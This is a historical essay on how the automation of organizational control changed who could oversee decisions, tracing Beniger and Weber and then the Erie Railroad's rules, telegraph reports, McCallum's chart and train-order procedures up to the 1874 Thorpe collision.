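# How past automation of organizational control changed who could oversee decisions: railroads, telegraphs, punched cards, computers and AI

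## What it means to oversee an organization

Organizational control is how an organization gets many people and machines to act as it intends. Someone gives instructions, someone finds out what happened, and someone corrects what went wrong. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, people did nearly all of this by talking, watching and writing letters. Since the 1840s, railroads, insurers, government offices and other large organizations have handed parts of it to printed rules, telegraph networks, signalling machines, punched cards, computers and artificial intelligence. This made much larger organizations workable, and it changed who could find out what an organization was doing and who could step in.

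Automation of control means using fixed rules, networks or machines to do some of the instructing, recording, checking or deciding that people did before. It does not require a machine. If a company's rulebook sets exactly how long a train conductor must wait at a siding, the conductor still gives the signal to start but no longer chooses when. The conductor has lost some discretion, the freedom to decide by their own judgment.

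### Control, oversight and accountability

Managers and lawmakers often use "control" and "oversight" to mean the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025) tried to distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* because laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight without clearly defining what it requires. They drew on a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan concluded that a board cannot do all three.

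Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during an operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy. Oversight detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, a hospital controls an infusion pump by capping the dose it will deliver, and oversees it by having a committee read the pump's records every month and ask about odd doses.

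Whether an activity counts as control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can treat the inspector as part of the line, which makes the inspection a form of control, or as a separate check on the line, which makes it oversight. The inspector does the same work either way, but the choice can affect how managers run the line.

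For the history of organizations, it is more useful to define oversight more broadly, as the ability of a person or body to learn what decisions others are making, judge them, and stop or change them. This definition includes some of what Manheim and Homewood would classify as control, but they note that oversight can prevent harm only where someone has a control to apply. A board that can dismiss a manager but never learns what the manager does has no oversight in this sense, and neither does a clerk who notices the same error every week but has no authority to correct it.

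Knowing enough to judge is probably the harder half of oversight. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one essential condition for oversight, and detection depends on understanding what is being overseen. Instruments can help, as a speedometer does by measuring speed more accurately than a driver's senses can. Merely adding a person does not help, and they warn about arrangements in which someone's whole job is to approve what a computer has already worked out, with no real opportunity to disagree.

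Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. It needs separate treatment because a company may keep records that show exactly what went wrong and still have nobody who must answer for it. In Manheim and Homewood's view, oversight can make accountability possible but does not ensure it.

Four questions come out of these definitions, and one can put them to a railroad of the 1850s as easily as to a benefits office today:

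- Who can see the decisions, and how soon?
- Who can stop a decision or change it?
- How do mistakes come to light?
- Who answers for them?

Who can see what is happening in an organization and who can correct it can change separately. A new reporting system may show the head office more than it knew before while taking away the local agent's authority to fix an obvious mistake.

### Oversight in person before 1840

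In a workshop or small mill of the 1820s, one person could usually answer all four questions. The owner or superintendent walked through the building, watched the work, ordered changes on the spot and found bad goods by handling them. Customers brought their complaints to the same person.

Distance made direct oversight difficult. James Beniger, a professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that until the Industrial Revolution even the largest economies ran "literally at a human pace", and people controlled trade and government through personal relationships and face-to-face dealings. According to excerpts from the book collected in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, colonial American merchants strongly preferred to do business with relatives because they had to manage distant transactions without fast communication or effective legal sanctions. Since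 they could not inspect their agents, they chose ones they thought they could trust.

Before 1840, owners could oversee most private businesses from the shop floor, but governments already ran organizations too large for that. The largest organization in the United States was the postal service, which grew from three thousand offices in 1815 to eight thousand in 1830. In the 1820s it employed more people than the peacetime armed forces, according to a passage of the history *What Hath God Wrought* reprinted in ThinkProgress' *Telecommunications Policy in the Early American Republic*. No postmaster general could supervise that many offices in person. In an interview, John and Jin (2021), *The Historical Role of Communications Networks*, the historian Richard John explains how the system was managed. From 1800, the rest of the mail passed through certain offices that served as distribution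 centers, and their managers coordinated its movement. John counts these managers as the nation's first middle managers. Alfred Chandler, the business historian who had traced middle management to the railroads of the mid-nineteenth century, accepted the correction.

### Beniger's crisis of control

Beniger argues that steam power caused a crisis of control, his term for a period in which innovation in communication and information processing lagged behind innovation in the use of energy. Wind, water and animals had moved goods at speeds that were "rarely more than a few miles per hour", as Kirkus Reviews quotes him. Steam engines then sped up both factories and transport, while the methods of tracking goods and giving orders about them stayed roughly the same.

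Railroads were the first to face this problem of oversight. Early American lines ran trains at up to thirty miles an hour, mostly on a single track, so two trains moving in opposite directions could meet head-on. The publisher's summary of *The Control Revolution*, hosted on Monoskop, also describes companies misplacing freight cars for months at a time. Shalizi argues in *The Information Society and the Information Economy* that caravans could perhaps manage without timetables, clerks and tracking, but railroads could not.

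In Beniger's account, two kinds of remedy closed the gap. One was bureaucracy, by which he meant coordinating many people toward explicit, impersonal goals. His main early example is the railroads' written rules and regular reports. The other was equipment for handling information, from the telegraph and the typewriter to the punched-card tabulator of the 1880s. Better control then made it worthwhile to run machinery even faster, which required more control. He thought this cycle had essentially turned the United States into an "information society" by the late 1930s, before the electronic computer, and he regarded microprocessors as only its latest stage. Whether the same is true of AI is disputed.

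Some of his evidence is too weak to justify his confidence. He reports, for instance, that more inventions in automatic control dealt with speed than with any other quantity. There were six, all after the mid-1780s, and he takes this as support for the claim that steam led "inevitably" to a greater need for control. By his own description, the figures establish a correlation in time. They fit his thesis, but they would also fit a history in which merchants, armies and officials wanted closer control for their own reasons and steam gave them the opportunity.

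### The case for politics

Several scholars distrust any history that treats organizational change as a result of new technology. In Press (2011), *The Richard John Interview*, John objects to "imputing agency" to technology. He is criticizing the general habit of explaining the telegraph and telephone by their technical properties, but his objection also applies to Beniger's use of "inevitably".

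John's best example is the optical telegraph of the 1790s, a chain of stations that passed signals along by line of sight. In France the state kept it as a monopoly and shut out ordinary people, including merchants. In the United States, he says, such an exclusion would have been inconceivable, and merchants ran optical telegraphs themselves. The two countries had much the same device but opposite rules about who could learn what it carried. He finds a similar contrast between the electric telegraph and the telephone. State laws encouraged many telegraph companies to compete, and their managers, pressed by investors for quick returns, served a narrow clientele. As late as 1880 the president of Western Union was telling people to post a letter if they wanted to send a message over a distance. Telephone companies needed franchises from city governments, and partly for that reason some of them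 began to court the general public in the 1890s. John later summed this up in his conversation with Jin by saying that political economy decided what became of the possibilities technology offered.

Webster and Robins (1989), in *Plan and Control*, agree with Beniger that enthusiasts for the microelectronics of the 1980s overstated its novelty, but they go further and treat the whole subject as one of unequal access to information and unequal control over it. Factory managers could appropriate their workers' knowledge through hierarchy alone, they argue, and states have oppressed people without computers. John (2001), in *Rendezvous with Information?*, reports that the sociologist Anthony Giddens dated the information society to the political decisions of nineteenth-century administrators and thought the train schedule a more transforming innovation than the steam engine. Shalizi, a friendlier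 critic, admired Beniger's book in a 1995 review of *The Control Revolution*, but found it odd that it had so little about armies, which depend on command, and almost nothing about countries other than the United States.

Beniger used "technology" to mean roughly whatever people can do, apart from what comes naturally to living things. That definition covers a train schedule as well as an engine, so Giddens's example is a weaker objection to Beniger than it seems, though I don't think the wide definition is much of a defense. Beniger also wrote, in a passage Whiki reproduces, that earlier social changes had prepared the way for the nineteenth-century revolution in information technology, even if they had not directly caused it.

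If "technology" includes bureaucracy as well as machines, the claim that technology drove the change is nearly true by definition, and it no longer explains why countries or companies organized themselves differently from one another.

Weller and Bawden (2005) take a better approach in *The social and technological origins of the information society*. They applied the idea of a control crisis to England between 1830 and 1900, deliberately leaving out the claim that machines determine history. They found two crises on the English railways, one of communication and one of organization, alongside growing government surveillance. The problem Beniger identified can therefore be accepted without his account of what caused the solution.

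The Post Office remains a problem for Beniger's argument. He says the railroad and telegraph fostered the postal system as a means of control, but the distribution centers John describes date from 1800, decades earlier. Steam can explain why a railroad company urgently needed to know where its trains were, but law, ownership and bargaining determined whether a shareholder, a state official or an injured passenger could read the company's reports.

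### What a form leaves out

An overseer who reads reports instead of watching the work compares one record with another, and so depends on what the record-keepers chose to write down. Beniger notes that the word "control" comes from a medieval Latin verb for comparing something "against the rolls", the paper cylinders that served as official records.

Beniger took the idea of rationalization from the German sociologist Max Weber and defined it as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". An office with a fixed number of clerks can govern far more people if it attends to only a few facts about each. Beniger and Nass (1984) called this preprocessing, a computer science term for selecting and structuring information beforehand so that it is easier to handle.

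In a late nineteenth-century factory, a slip of paper accompanied each order, and the foreman recorded on it the order number, machine, worker, hours, material and wages. By adding up a thousand slips, a clerk in the office could tell the owner which jobs cost too much, something no owner could have learned by walking around. But suppose one job took nine hours instead of five because the castings had arrived cracked. The foreman would know the reason, but the slip had a space for hours and none for cracks, so the clerk would think the worker was slow. To find out why the job took so long, the owner would have to go back to the shop floor or ask someone who had been there.

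Whoever designs the form therefore decides, before any work begins, which mistakes a distant reader can find. The form has to leave details out, because nobody in the office could have read a page from the foreman about every job.

### Weber on officials and their masters

The people who fill in the forms and keep the files know things that their superiors do not, and Weber (1864–1920) thought this gave them power, even though in principle they only carry out orders. His wife Marianne published his account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* in 1921/22, after his death. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarize his model as a hierarchy of trained, disciplined public servants who follow rules, treat cases impersonally and hold their posts on merit.

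Weber's *Bureaucracy* argues that, in practice, the "political master" is a "dilettante" compared with the trained official, who is an expert. This is true whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people with the right to vote officials out. Officials protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret where they can, well beyond fields such as diplomacy where secrecy has a practical purpose, and by resisting a parliament's attempts to get information from its own experts. Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch who issued many decrees on the abolition of serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

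Weber left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing everywhere, and he denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful, since slaves had been indispensable too. He relies on historical examples that he chose, and a different selection might show rulers getting their way more often. But the mechanism is plausible even if officials are honest, because overseers who get all their information from the people they oversee can judge them only by what they report.

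Weber also described how rulers dealt with officials who knew more than they did. Some rulers set up councils in which experts had to argue in front of one another, which kept each of them in check. Others gained more by allowing criticism from outside. Weber thought a constitutional king could often control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because public critics told him things his officials would not, while an absolute monarch depended on his officials for everything he knew. He thought businessmen were the one group who regularly knew more than the state's experts, though only in their own trades. He observed that a mistake in official statistics does not directly hurt the official responsible, whereas a mistake in a firm's calculations loses the firm money and may ruin it.

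## Railroad rules and reports, 1841–1857

The Western Railroad of Massachusetts ran from the end of the Boston and Worcester line across the Berkshire Hills to the New York border. It opened as far as Springfield in October 1839 and Albany in December 1841, according to Catskill Archive's *History of the Railways*. According to Twain's Geography's *Western RR*, the mountain division opened in sections during 1841, from both ends inward. Two of the company's trains collided that year, before the line was finished.

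The inquiry that followed led the company to reorganize. Managers defined the lines of authority so that each employee knew whose orders to follow. They also set a timetable and took away the crews' discretion to deviate from it.

The ban on discretion makes sense on a single track without a telegraph. Suppose a conductor reaches the siding where he should meet an opposing train and finds nobody there. He may have good reason to think the other train has broken down and that he can safely go on, but the other conductor can't know he has reasoned this way. Without messages, each can predict what the other will do only if both keep to the printed schedule, even when departing from it seems sensible.

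The timetable gave the people in the office limited help. It showed where every train ought to be, but they learned where a train had actually been only when its crew came in or somebody sent word. With rules in place, they could say afterwards who had broken one, but they still couldn't see a mistake in time to stop it.

Timetables also worked poorly when trains were late. Daniel McCallum, who ran the New York and Erie Railroad in the mid-1850s, described in his report to its stockholders the usual practice on lines without a telegraph. The train that reached the passing place first waited a few minutes and then moved slowly forward, expecting to meet the other. If they met between stations, the one that had not yet reached the halfway post had to back up. Conductors followed general rules as they understood them, so whenever a train was late, they regained the discretion that the timetable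 had removed.

McCallum also calculated how much faster a late train had to run to meet another on time. A train due to run at thirty miles an hour that loses five minutes, and must meet another train ten miles on, has to run at forty. If its proper speed is forty, it has to run at sixty, and he thought it would probably fail to do so, or succeed only "at a fearful risk of accident". In either case, the lateness affected the opposing train and every train waiting for that one.

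### Fifty miles and five hundred

McCallum was a self-taught bridge builder who had run one of the Erie's five divisions before he took charge of operations on the whole line in 1854. The Erie had nearly 500 miles of track, more than 200 locomotives and about 3,000 cars. Few businesses had come near that size. Chandler (1965) estimated in *The Railroads* that the largest steamboat line on the western rivers rarely cost more than $175,000 a year to run. The Western Railroad spent that much on wages alone in 1850, and the Pennsylvania Railroad's transportation department had a payroll of over $1 million in 1854.

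McCallum thought that a superintendent could manage a fifty-mile road tolerably well even with a poor set of rules, because he could be on the line nearly all the time, knew every employee personally, and could settle questions as they came up. On a five-hundred-mile road none of this held, and rules borrowed from a short line would fail.

He used this to explain why long railroads cost more per mile to operate than short ones. He told the stockholders that the long roads lacked a system "perfect in its details, properly adapted and vigilantly enforced", and that length itself was not to blame. He was defending his own reforms and had no long railroad with a good system to compare with one that had a bad system, so this was more a conjecture than a finding. But his description of why personal supervision broke down doesn't depend on the cost figures, and it is hard to dispute.

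The telegraph already gave the Erie an unprecedented supply of news about delays and accidents, as Rosenthal (2013) points out in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*. Managers had trouble using this news because one late train could disrupt many others and no one person could rearrange them all.

McCallum set out six principles for a better system:

1. Divide responsibilities properly.
2. Give people enough power to carry out their responsibilities, so that these are real.
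3. Have some means of knowing whether they carry them out faithfully.
4. Report every dereliction of duty promptly, so that somebody can correct it at once.
5. Collect this information through daily reports and checks that neither embarrass the principal officers nor weaken their influence over subordinates.
6. Make the whole a single system, in which the general superintendent can detect errors immediately and also identify the person at fault.

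McCallum's second principle was that an officer who must answer for a result should have the power to bring it about. He therefore let each officer appoint, with the general superintendent's approval, the people for whose acts he was responsible, and dismiss any of them when the officer judged that the company's interests required it.

He also insisted that subordinates take orders from, and answer to, only their immediate superiors. He argued that a foreman can't enforce obedience if a senior officer gives the foreman's men orders directly. This is sound advice for getting orders carried out, but it weakens oversight. A brakeman who thought his conductor was dangerous had to take the matter up with the conductor, and none of the six principles provided for an appeal.

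### Hourly, daily and monthly reports

According to passages of the report collected in Quotewise's *Daniel McCallum*, telegraph operators sent in the position of every passenger train and the principal freight trains each hour. If a passenger train reached a station more than ten minutes late, or a freight train more than half an hour late, the conductor had to tell the operator why, and the operator telegraphed the reason to the general superintendent. Clerks entered this information on a large table as it arrived, so anyone looking at the table could see the progress of trains in both directions on every division.

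The general superintendent in New York received train positions once an hour. A freight train running at fifteen miles an hour covered fifteen miles between reports, so admirers exaggerated when they claimed that he could tell from his office, to within a mile, where any engine or car was. He could work out a train's position between reports if it was keeping to the timetable. When it wasn't, which was when he most needed to know, he had only its last report and perhaps a conductor's explanation. This was still far more than anybody in an office had known in 1841.

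Slower paper reports covered cost and conduct. McCallum wanted the head of operations to have "a complete daily history of details in all their minutiae". He thought a railroad could pay dividends without one only if it was profitable enough to survive loose management.

Model forms from the same years show how clerks could check one employee's report against another's without anyone from the head office watching the trains. The locomotive engineer made a weekly return of the times he reached and left each station and the fuel he took on. The man in charge of the woodpile at each station sent in his own register of the fuel he had given to each engine. If an engineer understated his fuel, his return would not match the registers unless several station men had made the same mistake. Clerks could likewise check the conductor's account of the cars he had picked up and dropped against the station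 master's return.

McCallum used these returns to calculate unit costs, such as the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile (a ton-mile), and the average load per car. The Erie's figures for the year ending in September 1855 follow.

| Cents per mile | One ton of freight | One passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Track, bridges and buildings | 0.191 | 0.253 |
| Locomotives, cars and machinery | 0.466 | 0.511 |
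| Wages on and about trains | 0.240 | 0.159 |
| Stations | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| General superintendence | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Total | 0.965 | 1.002 |

A director who had never been west of the Hudson could learn from these figures that engines and cars accounted for nearly half the cost of moving freight, and that train crews cost 50 percent more per ton than per passenger. He could also compare costs with the Erie's income, which the following year was 2.37 cents per ton-mile and 2.02 cents per passenger-mile.

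McCallum also meant to judge officers by these figures. He expected that comparing the divisions' accounts would show, "in a manner not to be mistaken", how able each officer was, and he hoped it would encourage them to compete.

### What the reports left out

Comparisons between divisions could mislead more easily than McCallum acknowledged. Engineers of the time estimated that a steady climb of twenty-five feet per mile raised a line's yearly operating cost by about a fifth. The accounts did not correct for this, so an able superintendent in hilly country could look worse than a mediocre one on flat land unless the reader knew the terrain and adjusted for it.

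The division superintendents also answered for things they did not control. McCallum held them responsible for running their divisions successfully and gave them most of the general superintendent's powers within those divisions. He withheld control of several matters, including the telegraph, the wood supply and the repair of engines and cars. If a badly repaired engine broke down and held up six trains, the delays appeared under the superintendent's division, even though the repair shop answered to somebody else. By McCallum's second principle, this part of the superintendent's responsibility was not real.

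Reports of delay had a different weakness. The conductor supplied the cause, though he was in charge of the train and often the person most likely to be at fault. The telegraph operator could confirm when the train came in, but he had not seen what happened ten miles back. The conductor also did not have to explain why a passenger train was nine minutes late, even if it was nine minutes late every day. The clerk could find that pattern in the table of positions if he looked for it, but he would not know the reasons.

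A train that made up a five-minute delay by running too fast, without an accident, would probably have left the best record. It arrived on time, so the conductor gave no explanation, and its cost per mile looked normal. Neither the hourly reports nor the unit costs recorded danger that had not yet led to an accident.

On a railroad organized in this way, the departments' reports reached the board through the general superintendent, who also carried the board's decisions back down. He could check a conductor's reports against a station master's and one division's against another's, but the directors had much less to check him with. Their position was roughly that of Weber's political master, who depends on his officials for what he knows about them.

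### Readings of the 1855 chart

In 1855 McCallum and a civil engineer, George Henshaw, drew the whole organization on a single sheet about a meter tall. The Library of Congress describes their *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization* as a branching tree that names every functional office, with the railroad's lines as straight rays from the general superintendent's office. The sheet also has a table of employees by class, based on the returns for September 1855. Historians often call the diagram the first modern organization chart.

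Alfred Chandler made McCallum famous among business historians without seeing the chart. According to Rosenthal, who came across a copy by chance at a conference, he relied on a detailed advertisement in the *American Railroad Journal*. His argument doesn't depend on the chart. He argued that railroads were the first companies to need new methods for raising and allocating capital, running a widely scattered plant and supervising thousands of specialized workers, and that their managers created the basic structure of the modern American corporation in meeting those needs.

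The Erie was only one of Chandler's cases. The Baltimore and Ohio had adopted a new system of management in February 1847, seven years before McCallum took charge at the Erie. Chandler suggests in a footnote that one reason may have had little to do with the line's size. Its president had spent the previous two years in England, raising money and serving as the American minister, and had no time for daily operations. McCallum told his stockholders that he had no precedent he could fully rely on. That may have been true for a line as long as his, but he was not starting from nothing. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted a similar organization in 1857, and by the end of the 1870s American railroads generally had a divisional structure. This supports Chandler's account of how far the model spread, although the Post Office had middle managers before the railroads did.

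Rosenthal focuses more on where decisions were made. McCallum's tree diagram puts the board at the roots, him and his chief officers at the trunk, and the divisions on the branches. She sees this as a reversal of the usual hierarchy. McCallum gave authority over daily scheduling to the division superintendents, who had the best information and were closest to any problems, and sent selected measures to the board for oversight and long-term decisions. In her words, he "gained control by giving up control". She contrasts this with modern generals, whose systems let them direct a battle in detail, and doubts that executives with the same ability should always use it.

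The note on the chart fits this reading less well than the picture does. In it McCallum and Henshaw call the board, which the picture shows as the roots of a tree, "the fountain of power" and describe authority passing from the directors to the president and from him through each rank to the lowest employee. The hourly reports also went to the general superintendent, so he could see a division's difficulties almost as soon as its own superintendent could, and could intervene if he wished.

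Rosenthal is right that McCallum delegated a great deal, but McCallum took some of the authority he gave division superintendents from the train crews. The conductor of a slow train had to report to his superintendent on reaching a station where a faster train was due to overtake him, and he could not leave before it passed without special orders. From New York, this decision appeared to have moved down to the division, but the conductor might once have made it himself.

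*The Chandlerian Panopticon*, a paper on American railroads between 1850 and 1890, combines Chandler's history with the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work on the panopticon. The panopticon is a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate from one place and others can watch the guards. The paper argues that railroad managers built organizations that "watched the watchers". A superintendent who knew that his own figures were being inspected had a reason to press harder on the people below him, so each layer of supervision strengthened the next.

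McCallum's own words support this reading well. His sixth principle requires a system that will "point out the delinquent", and he expected comparing accounts to show how his officers ranked. This reading doesn't conflict with Rosenthal's, because a general superintendent can safely delegate when he can quickly see what his delegates do. The prison comparison is misleading in one respect, because watching the crews also helped prevent collisions, which the crews wanted to avoid as much as anyone.

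### Rule 6 and the engineers

McCallum's system met its most serious resistance over Rule 6, under which the Erie held a locomotive engineer responsible for running off a switch, even if a switchman had signalled him to come on. A switch is the movable track that sends a train onto one line or another, and a train can derail at a switch set the wrong way.

The rule can be defended. Only the engineer could stop the train, and a switchman could give the wrong signal. An engineer who knew that the signal would not excuse him had a reason to look at the rails himself, which gave the company a second check on every switch without hiring anyone. McCallum may well have reasoned this way. In his report he doubted the value of some new inventions for stopping trains suddenly, because men who relied on them might grow reckless and so increase the danger. An engineer who relied on a switchman's signal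 could become reckless in the same way.

But the engineer did not set the switch. On a large railroad of the period, a switchman answered to the station agent, and an engineer on the road answered to his conductor. Under the rule about immediate superiors, the engineer could not give the switchman an order or discipline him for carelessness. He controlled only his own speed, and the Erie had 433 switches. An engineer who slowed down at each one until he could see how it was set would have lost time, and if he lost more than ten minutes with a passenger train, his conductor would have had to explain the delay to the New York office.

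Whether the rule was fair depends on what the engineer could see. If he was slowing for a station in daylight, he could reasonably be expected to notice a switch set the wrong way. At night or at speed, he might not see it until it was too late to stop, so the signal was the best evidence he had. A rule that punished only engineers who could have seen the danger and went on anyway would have held men responsible for what they could control. Rule 6 also punished engineers who could not have seen it in time, which broke McCallum's second principle, that a responsibility should come with enough power to carry it out.

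Holding the engineer at fault whatever had happened also made accidents less informative, because managers had little need to find out why the switch was wrong. The switchman might have been careless or exhausted, or the mechanism might have stuck. The company could assign blame quickly and leave the actual cause uncorrected.

The engineers struck in 1854, the year McCallum took charge, and again in 1856. They were hard to replace because railroads wanted men who had served in a locomotive machine shop. The strikes did serious harm to everyone, but they probably also made the directors aware of objections missing from the reports, which covered train positions and unit costs. Otherwise, an engineer could complain only to the superior who enforced the rule.

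McCallum resigned in February 1857, saying that the directors disagreed about discipline on the railroad and that "a respectable number" of them held views somewhat at variance with his own. The directors had the power to change how he ran the railroad, but they had received his figures for nearly three years before the dispute over discipline led to his resignation. After the Erie went bankrupt in 1859, the company brought back Charles Minot, the superintendent McCallum had replaced.

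## Moving trains by telegraph order, 1851–1907

Charles Minot had begun moving the Erie's trains by telegraph before McCallum replaced him. In the fall of 1851 he was on a westbound train that had stopped at Turner, New York, to wait for an eastbound one. RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* tells the story as the conductor, William Stewart, remembered it. Minot telegraphed Goshen, fourteen miles up the line, and learned that the eastbound train had not left there. He ordered the agent to hold it and handed Stewart a written order for the locomotive engineer: "Run to Goshen regardless of opposing train." The engineer, Isaac Lewis, refused, and refused again when Minot told him in person to go. So Minot drove the locomotive to Goshen himself, while Lewis rode in the last seat of the last car.

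Scientific American's 1869 article *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals* dates the event to 1850 and gives Minot's destination as Port Jervis, but the engineer refuses in that version too. Other crews had already refused telegraph orders to pass a station where the timetable required them to wait.

Lewis had good reason to refuse. Minot wanted him to disregard the timetable because of a message about another train, but Lewis could neither see that train nor question the agent who had received the message. Before crews would routinely run on such orders, railroads had to give them better grounds to believe that the other train had received its instructions.

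### The Erie's procedure

By 1869 the Erie had a fixed procedure, and Scientific American credits McCallum with many of its forms. Changing a meeting place went roughly like this:

1. Operators at the stations telegraphed the times at which trains arrived and left.
2. The dispatcher, the officer who directed trains from an office, followed these times on a sheet much like McCallum's table of train positions. He could see which train was late and where it could now meet the others.
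3. He telegraphed an order to the station where a train was waiting. It directed the crew to run to a named station "regardless of" a numbered train, and it ended with 31, the code for "How do you understand?"
4. The operator wrote the order down and read it aloud to the conductor and the engineer.
5. The conductor and engineer sent back an answer over their names. It began with 32, the code for "I understand I am to", and stated the order again.
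6. Once the receiving operator had announced that all was right, the train could go.

The fifth step was a repeat-back, in which whoever received an instruction had to repeat it to the sender before acting. This caught a misheard station or a wrong train number. It was a weaker test of whether the crew had understood the order, because the reply followed the order's wording so closely that a tired conductor could give it correctly without thinking.

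Only one person on a division could issue orders at any one time. *The Train Wire*, a manual that J. A. Anderson wrote in 1883 and revised in 1891, describes an accident that shows why. A skilful official stepped in to help a dispatcher during an emergency, each man thought the other had seen to the delivery of an order, and two trains collided. Anderson, a former division superintendent on the Pennsylvania Railroad, also recalled sitting on a delayed train while the superintendent wrote an order on a scrap of paper held against the side of a building. Nothing went wrong, but Anderson didn't trust that railroad's telegraph afterwards.

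The Erie's managers did not rely on the telegraph alone. Crews had to approach every stopping place as if another train were already standing there. A passenger conductor who was to meet a freight train could not leave until the other conductor reported that the freight train was safely on the side track. If an accident cut off orders from the dispatcher, the station agent could stop trains himself.

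Before telegraph orders, conductors regained discretion whenever a train was late. Afterward, they had to wait for an order from a dispatcher, who signed it in the superintendent's name and was the only person who knew where all the trains were.

### Single and duplicate orders

Anderson described two ways of writing a train order, which he called the "single order" and the "duplicate order". In his example, trains No. 4 and No. 5 are to meet at a station called Alton. No. 5 is the superior train, meaning No. 4 must normally keep out of its way.

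Suppose the timetable has trains No. 4 and No. 5 meet at Dover, and No. 5 is an hour late. If everyone follows the timetable, No. 4 will wait at Dover until No. 5 arrives. The dispatcher would rather have No. 4 use the hour to run on to Alton, the next station, and have No. 5 wait for it there. Salem is beyond Alton, and No. 5 must pass it on the way.

With single orders, the dispatcher usually first tells an operator ahead of No. 5 to hold it. Then he writes to the crew of No. 5, "You will not pass Alton until train No. 4 arrives", and to the crew of No. 4, "You will run to Alton regardless of train No. 5." With a duplicate order, he sends both crews the same sentence, usually at the same time: "Trains No. 4 and No. 5 will meet at Alton."

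Suppose the dispatcher is distracted and writes "Salem" in the single order to No. 4. If No. 5 is still on its way, No. 4 will run through Alton and meet it head-on between the two stations. Repeating the orders back does not reveal the mistake, because each crew correctly repeats what the dispatcher sent: No. 4 is to run to Salem, and No. 5 is to wait at Alton. If he makes the same slip in a duplicate order, both crews receive "Salem" and No. 5 waits there, so the trains lose some time but do not collide.

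| What goes wrong | Single orders | Duplicate order |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher gives the two trains different meeting places | The repeat-back misses it | There is only one text, so it cannot happen |
| An operator writes down the wrong station | The repeat-back catches it | The repeat-back catches it |
| An operator does not deliver one train's order | The dispatcher finds out only if he waits for that crew's answer before releasing the other train | The same |
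| The dispatcher forgets that an extra train is on the line | Nothing catches it | Nothing catches it |

Anderson claimed that with duplicate orders, no oversight by the dispatcher in preparing them could cause a collision. That is too strong, because a dispatcher could send out an extra freight train, forget it, and then send another toward it. Each order would be sound on its own, but neither would mention the other train. Anderson's requirement that crews follow the ordinary rules toward every train their order did not mention was only a partial safeguard, since it worked for trains in the timetable and extras were not listed there.

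The duplicate order also improved oversight by letting each crew read what the other had been told, which Lewis could not do in 1851. A crew with a single order knew only its own instructions and had to assume that the dispatcher had given the other crew compatible ones.

Railroad officers who preferred single orders objected that the duplicate form did not explicitly state how far either train could go. Anderson thought this trivial, since an order to meet at Alton can only mean that each train may go to Alton and no farther until both are there. Others expected more telegraphing and slower trains. He replied that superintendents who had switched found they sent a third fewer messages. Anderson was an advocate who relied on the testimony of people pleased with having switched, and he gave no accident figures for either system, though his argument about mismatched orders doesn't depend on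 them.

Anderson admitted that many dispatchers had moved heavy traffic safely with single orders, through mental feats that he said would astonish an outsider, but he did not want safety to depend on such people. Dispatchers told him that the strain was severe because a single slip might kill somebody. One of them visited an office that used duplicate orders and was surprised at how little the staff seemed to have on their minds. Anderson wrote that with the duplicate form, a company could give the work to "comparatively unskilled hands" and still be safe, though perhaps slow.

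The station operators were often young, because railroads paid too little to attract or keep older men. Anderson thought higher pay would bring more careful operators, but left each officer to decide how to balance economy and safety. Meanwhile, he wanted the work made "as nearly automatic or mechanical as possible". Railroads already had the telegraph, so they automated control without a new machine, by using fixed wording in place of the dispatcher's memory and the operator's maturity.

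### What the crews had to read

Even a well-designed order was useless if the crew could not read it. Many railroads wrote orders on yellow tissue paper, which crumpled, blew about and soaked up rain, and engineers had to read it by lantern light. Anderson had found a white paper that was strong enough to avoid these faults but thin enough to make seven copies at once. The conductor and engineer each needed a copy, and the operator kept one. Anderson also told operators to write directly into the copying book, because each recopying could introduce an error.

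Long orders were also dangerous. Early one morning in March 1888, an operator on the Pennsylvania's Philadelphia Division took down a nine-line order setting out the meetings of eight trains. The crew of the first section of train No. 9 needed only the top line, but the crew of the first section of No. 6 needed five, and if the conductor skipped one, his train would run past a place where it was due to meet another train. Anderson called this perhaps the least objectionable way to combine several movements in one order, but still advised against it. He wanted each meeting on its own sheet, with the sheets in a clip where the engineer could see them as he drove.

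He also wanted the operators' books and the crews' used orders sent to headquarters, where someone could check that they were legible and followed the rules. Together with the consecutive number on each order, these records gave railroads an audit trail, from which someone else could later work out how a decision came about. The records were available every day, but a superintendent learned from them only if somebody read them.

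### Thorpe, September 10, 1874

England's worst telegraph collision of the period happened on a short single-track section of the Great Eastern Railway between Norwich and Brundall. The mail train from Yarmouth normally waited at Brundall until the evening express from Norwich had passed. When the express was late, the night inspector at Norwich could have a message sent to bring the mail train forward first.

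On September 10 the express was late, and the inspector, Alfred Cooper, spoke to the telegraph clerk, John Robson, about calling up the mail train. The office logged the message to Brundall at 9:24 p.m., according to the publisher Pen & Sword's online description of a history of the accident. The express came in almost immediately, and Cooper sent it on. Then he grew worried about the message, ran back to the telegraph office and found that it had been sent. Robson wired Brundall to stop the mail, and Brundall replied, "Mail gone." The stationmaster at Norwich had an engine and carriages made ready and sent for surgeons before anyone had news of a crash.

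In 1874, two trains collided at Thorpe on a curve in heavy rain. The collision killed twenty-six people, according to Norfolk Record Office's *Great Thorpe Railway Disaster 1874 on its 150th Anniversary* (2024). Captain Tyler led the inquiry for the Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways. He called it Britain's "most serious collision between trains meeting one another on a single line". The Great Yarmouth Mercury reports that a second track already lay beside the first, but trains could not use it until the Board of Trade had inspected and approved it.

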